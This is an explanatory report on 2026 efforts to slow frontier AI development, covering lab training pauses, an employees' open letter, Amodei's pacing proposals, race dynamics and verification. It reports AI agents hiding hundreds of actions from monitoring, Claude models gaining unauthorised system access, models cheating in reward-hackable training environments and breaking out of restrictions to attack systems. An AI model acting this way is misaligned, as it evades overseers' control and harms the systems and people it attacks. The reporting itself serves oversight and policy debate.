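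One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version with the fix. The pause therefore helped other organisations too. Outsiders have less reason to be confident about OpenAI's own systems. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

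Anthropic's pauses followed three incidents, disclosed on July 30, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It used the time to build software that detects an escape attempt, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, but some environments still needed manual review or a newer version of the software.

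An earlier freeze at Anthropic is the clearest evidence of what a company can do with extra time. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the system and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. Some of these environments let a model earn rewards by cheating.

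Anthropic later trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its restrictions and attacked other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic was testing its own explanation, but the comparison suggests that a month spent repairing training environments can prevent serious misbehaviour. The repairs still missed some problems, partly because human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

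*Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the pauses, points out that both companies suspended only the parts of their work they couldn't trust. If capability doubles every four months, even a complete 11-day stop leaves it only about 6% lower than it would otherwise have been. Engineers can use such pauses to fix known faults, but legislatures gain almost no time from them.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

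On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Chief executives and chief scientists were among its 1,134 signatories that day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter argues that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development.

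In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi reads the signatories' letter as a request to prepare the means of coordinating a slowdown later. They did not ask for an immediate one. Preparing early makes sense for the same reason standing powers do, since negotiating how to measure and enforce a slowdown could take longer than an emergency allows.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were responding too slowly to AI. He compared them to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a day to say hello. By September he also wanted to slow AI down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of more capable AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group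 of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* explains that the second step includes a waiver of competition law, since rivals normally can't agree to hold back products. The third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

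Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Amodei argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make models safer.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, which makes the top level of his September plan hard to see as a practical goal.

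As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this inadequate. He imagines a case in which only six more generations remain before a critical point, so the waits would total 12 weeks. The actual delay would be shorter, because Anthropic could continue the research with its older models during each wait.

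### What a year or two would allow

How much AI companies would have to slow down depends on how close the danger is. If a dangerous capability is a year away at the present pace, halving the pace gains one year, and cutting it to a third gains two. If the capability is six months away, gaining one year requires cutting the pace to a third.

Recent experience suggests what institutions could finish in that time, if they started when the slowdown did.

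| Task | Time taken in a recent case | Done in one year? | Done in two? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend an existing EU law | About 8 months for the Digital Omnibus | Yes | Yes |
| Carry out a planned Ethereum upgrade | About 14 months | No | Yes |
| Pass a state law and begin safety audits | About 19 months in Illinois, from the new text to the first audit duties | No | Yes |
| Pass a law as large as the EU AI Act | 39 months, before most duties applied | No | No |
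| Write an international AI standard | Four to five years | No | No |

A slowdown would most benefit work already under way. The EU's main high-risk duties apply from December 2027, and Illinois's first audit duties begin a month later. If the slowdown began now, the models covered by these duties could change less before the duties take effect.

Slowing the AI systems would help even where an institution didn't finish in time. If a slowdown lengthened a problem's doubling time from four months to eight, the problem would grow 3.2-fold instead of tenfold during a 13.5-month Ethereum upgrade. A safeguard designed at the start would then be more likely to work at the end.

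### Would rivals continue?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view that any company would lose out by slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so an agreement to slow down needs penalties for breaking it as well as proof that the rival has stopped.

The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a two-player race. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and whether the prize exists at all. In some conditions, both players race. In others, both would prefer to pause but fear that the other won't, and reliable verification could be enough to reassure them. In still others, the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up.

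OpenAI's behaviour shows that a company can withstand a short pause on its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was holding back training, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI still released Astra within weeks. A year-long pause would cost a company far more, and no frontier company has tried one.

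Amodei wants to keep China from catching up by restricting its access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft. The New Indian Express objects that in the preprint's model, a competitor that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence about incidents might therefore do more to bring about an agreement than Amodei's plan assumes, although chip controls could still limit the damage if China refused to sign one.

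### Could anyone check?

The New Indian Express compares a limit on AI progress with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Satellites could later count missiles, but a data centre training a more capable model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

Amodei's answer to this is embedded evaluators, who could see what a company was training. He compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he also questions whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to go public.

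Karpf is right about penalties, but evaluators would be useful even before a law set any, because outsiders currently know so little. In mid-August the press contrasted OpenAI's caution with Anthropic's confidence. Anthropic had probably suspended its higher-risk training by then, but it didn't say so publicly until August 31. Evaluators inside both companies could have known about the suspension at the time. Evaluators would help less with an agreement between the United States and China, since neither government is likely to give the other's inspectors the access to its best laboratories that an employee has.

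### What would delay cost, and who would use the time?

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei, who expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a new treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, each year of delay means 100,000 more deaths. Supporters of a slowdown reply that it can reduce a much larger risk, but nobody can measure that reduction well. Slowing only the use of AI to build more capable AI would do less harm, because doctors and biologists could keep using existing models.

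The extra time also helps only if people use it. Amodei says this is why a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when another open letter called for a six-month pause. The models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents, so researchers could learn little from them about how agents might go wrong. Researchers can now study real failures in today's models, and the repairs at both companies support his argument that engineers would use the time well.

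Legislatures give less reason for confidence. Congress could easily spend an extra year arguing about whether states may regulate AI. Making a slowdown conditional on progress would help, for example by letting companies speed up once auditors were ready and emergency shutdowns had passed their tests. Häggström would object that this still leaves the companies heading towards the danger. He compares Amodei's first proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop.

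### The American and Chinese governments

President Trump rejected a general slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the New Indian Express. His administration has nevertheless delayed individual models, so it already has ways to slow a release. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials examined its capabilities.

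The response from China was also hostile. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI through technological barriers and a monopoly on regulation. A newspaper's criticism isn't a formal government position, but the complaint is predictable because Amodei asks for China's cooperation in the same essay in which he asks Washington to restrict China's access to chips.

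In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a smaller form of cooperation that Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The hotline could help each country learn of a dangerous incident sooner, but it wouldn't limit how quickly either country develops AI.
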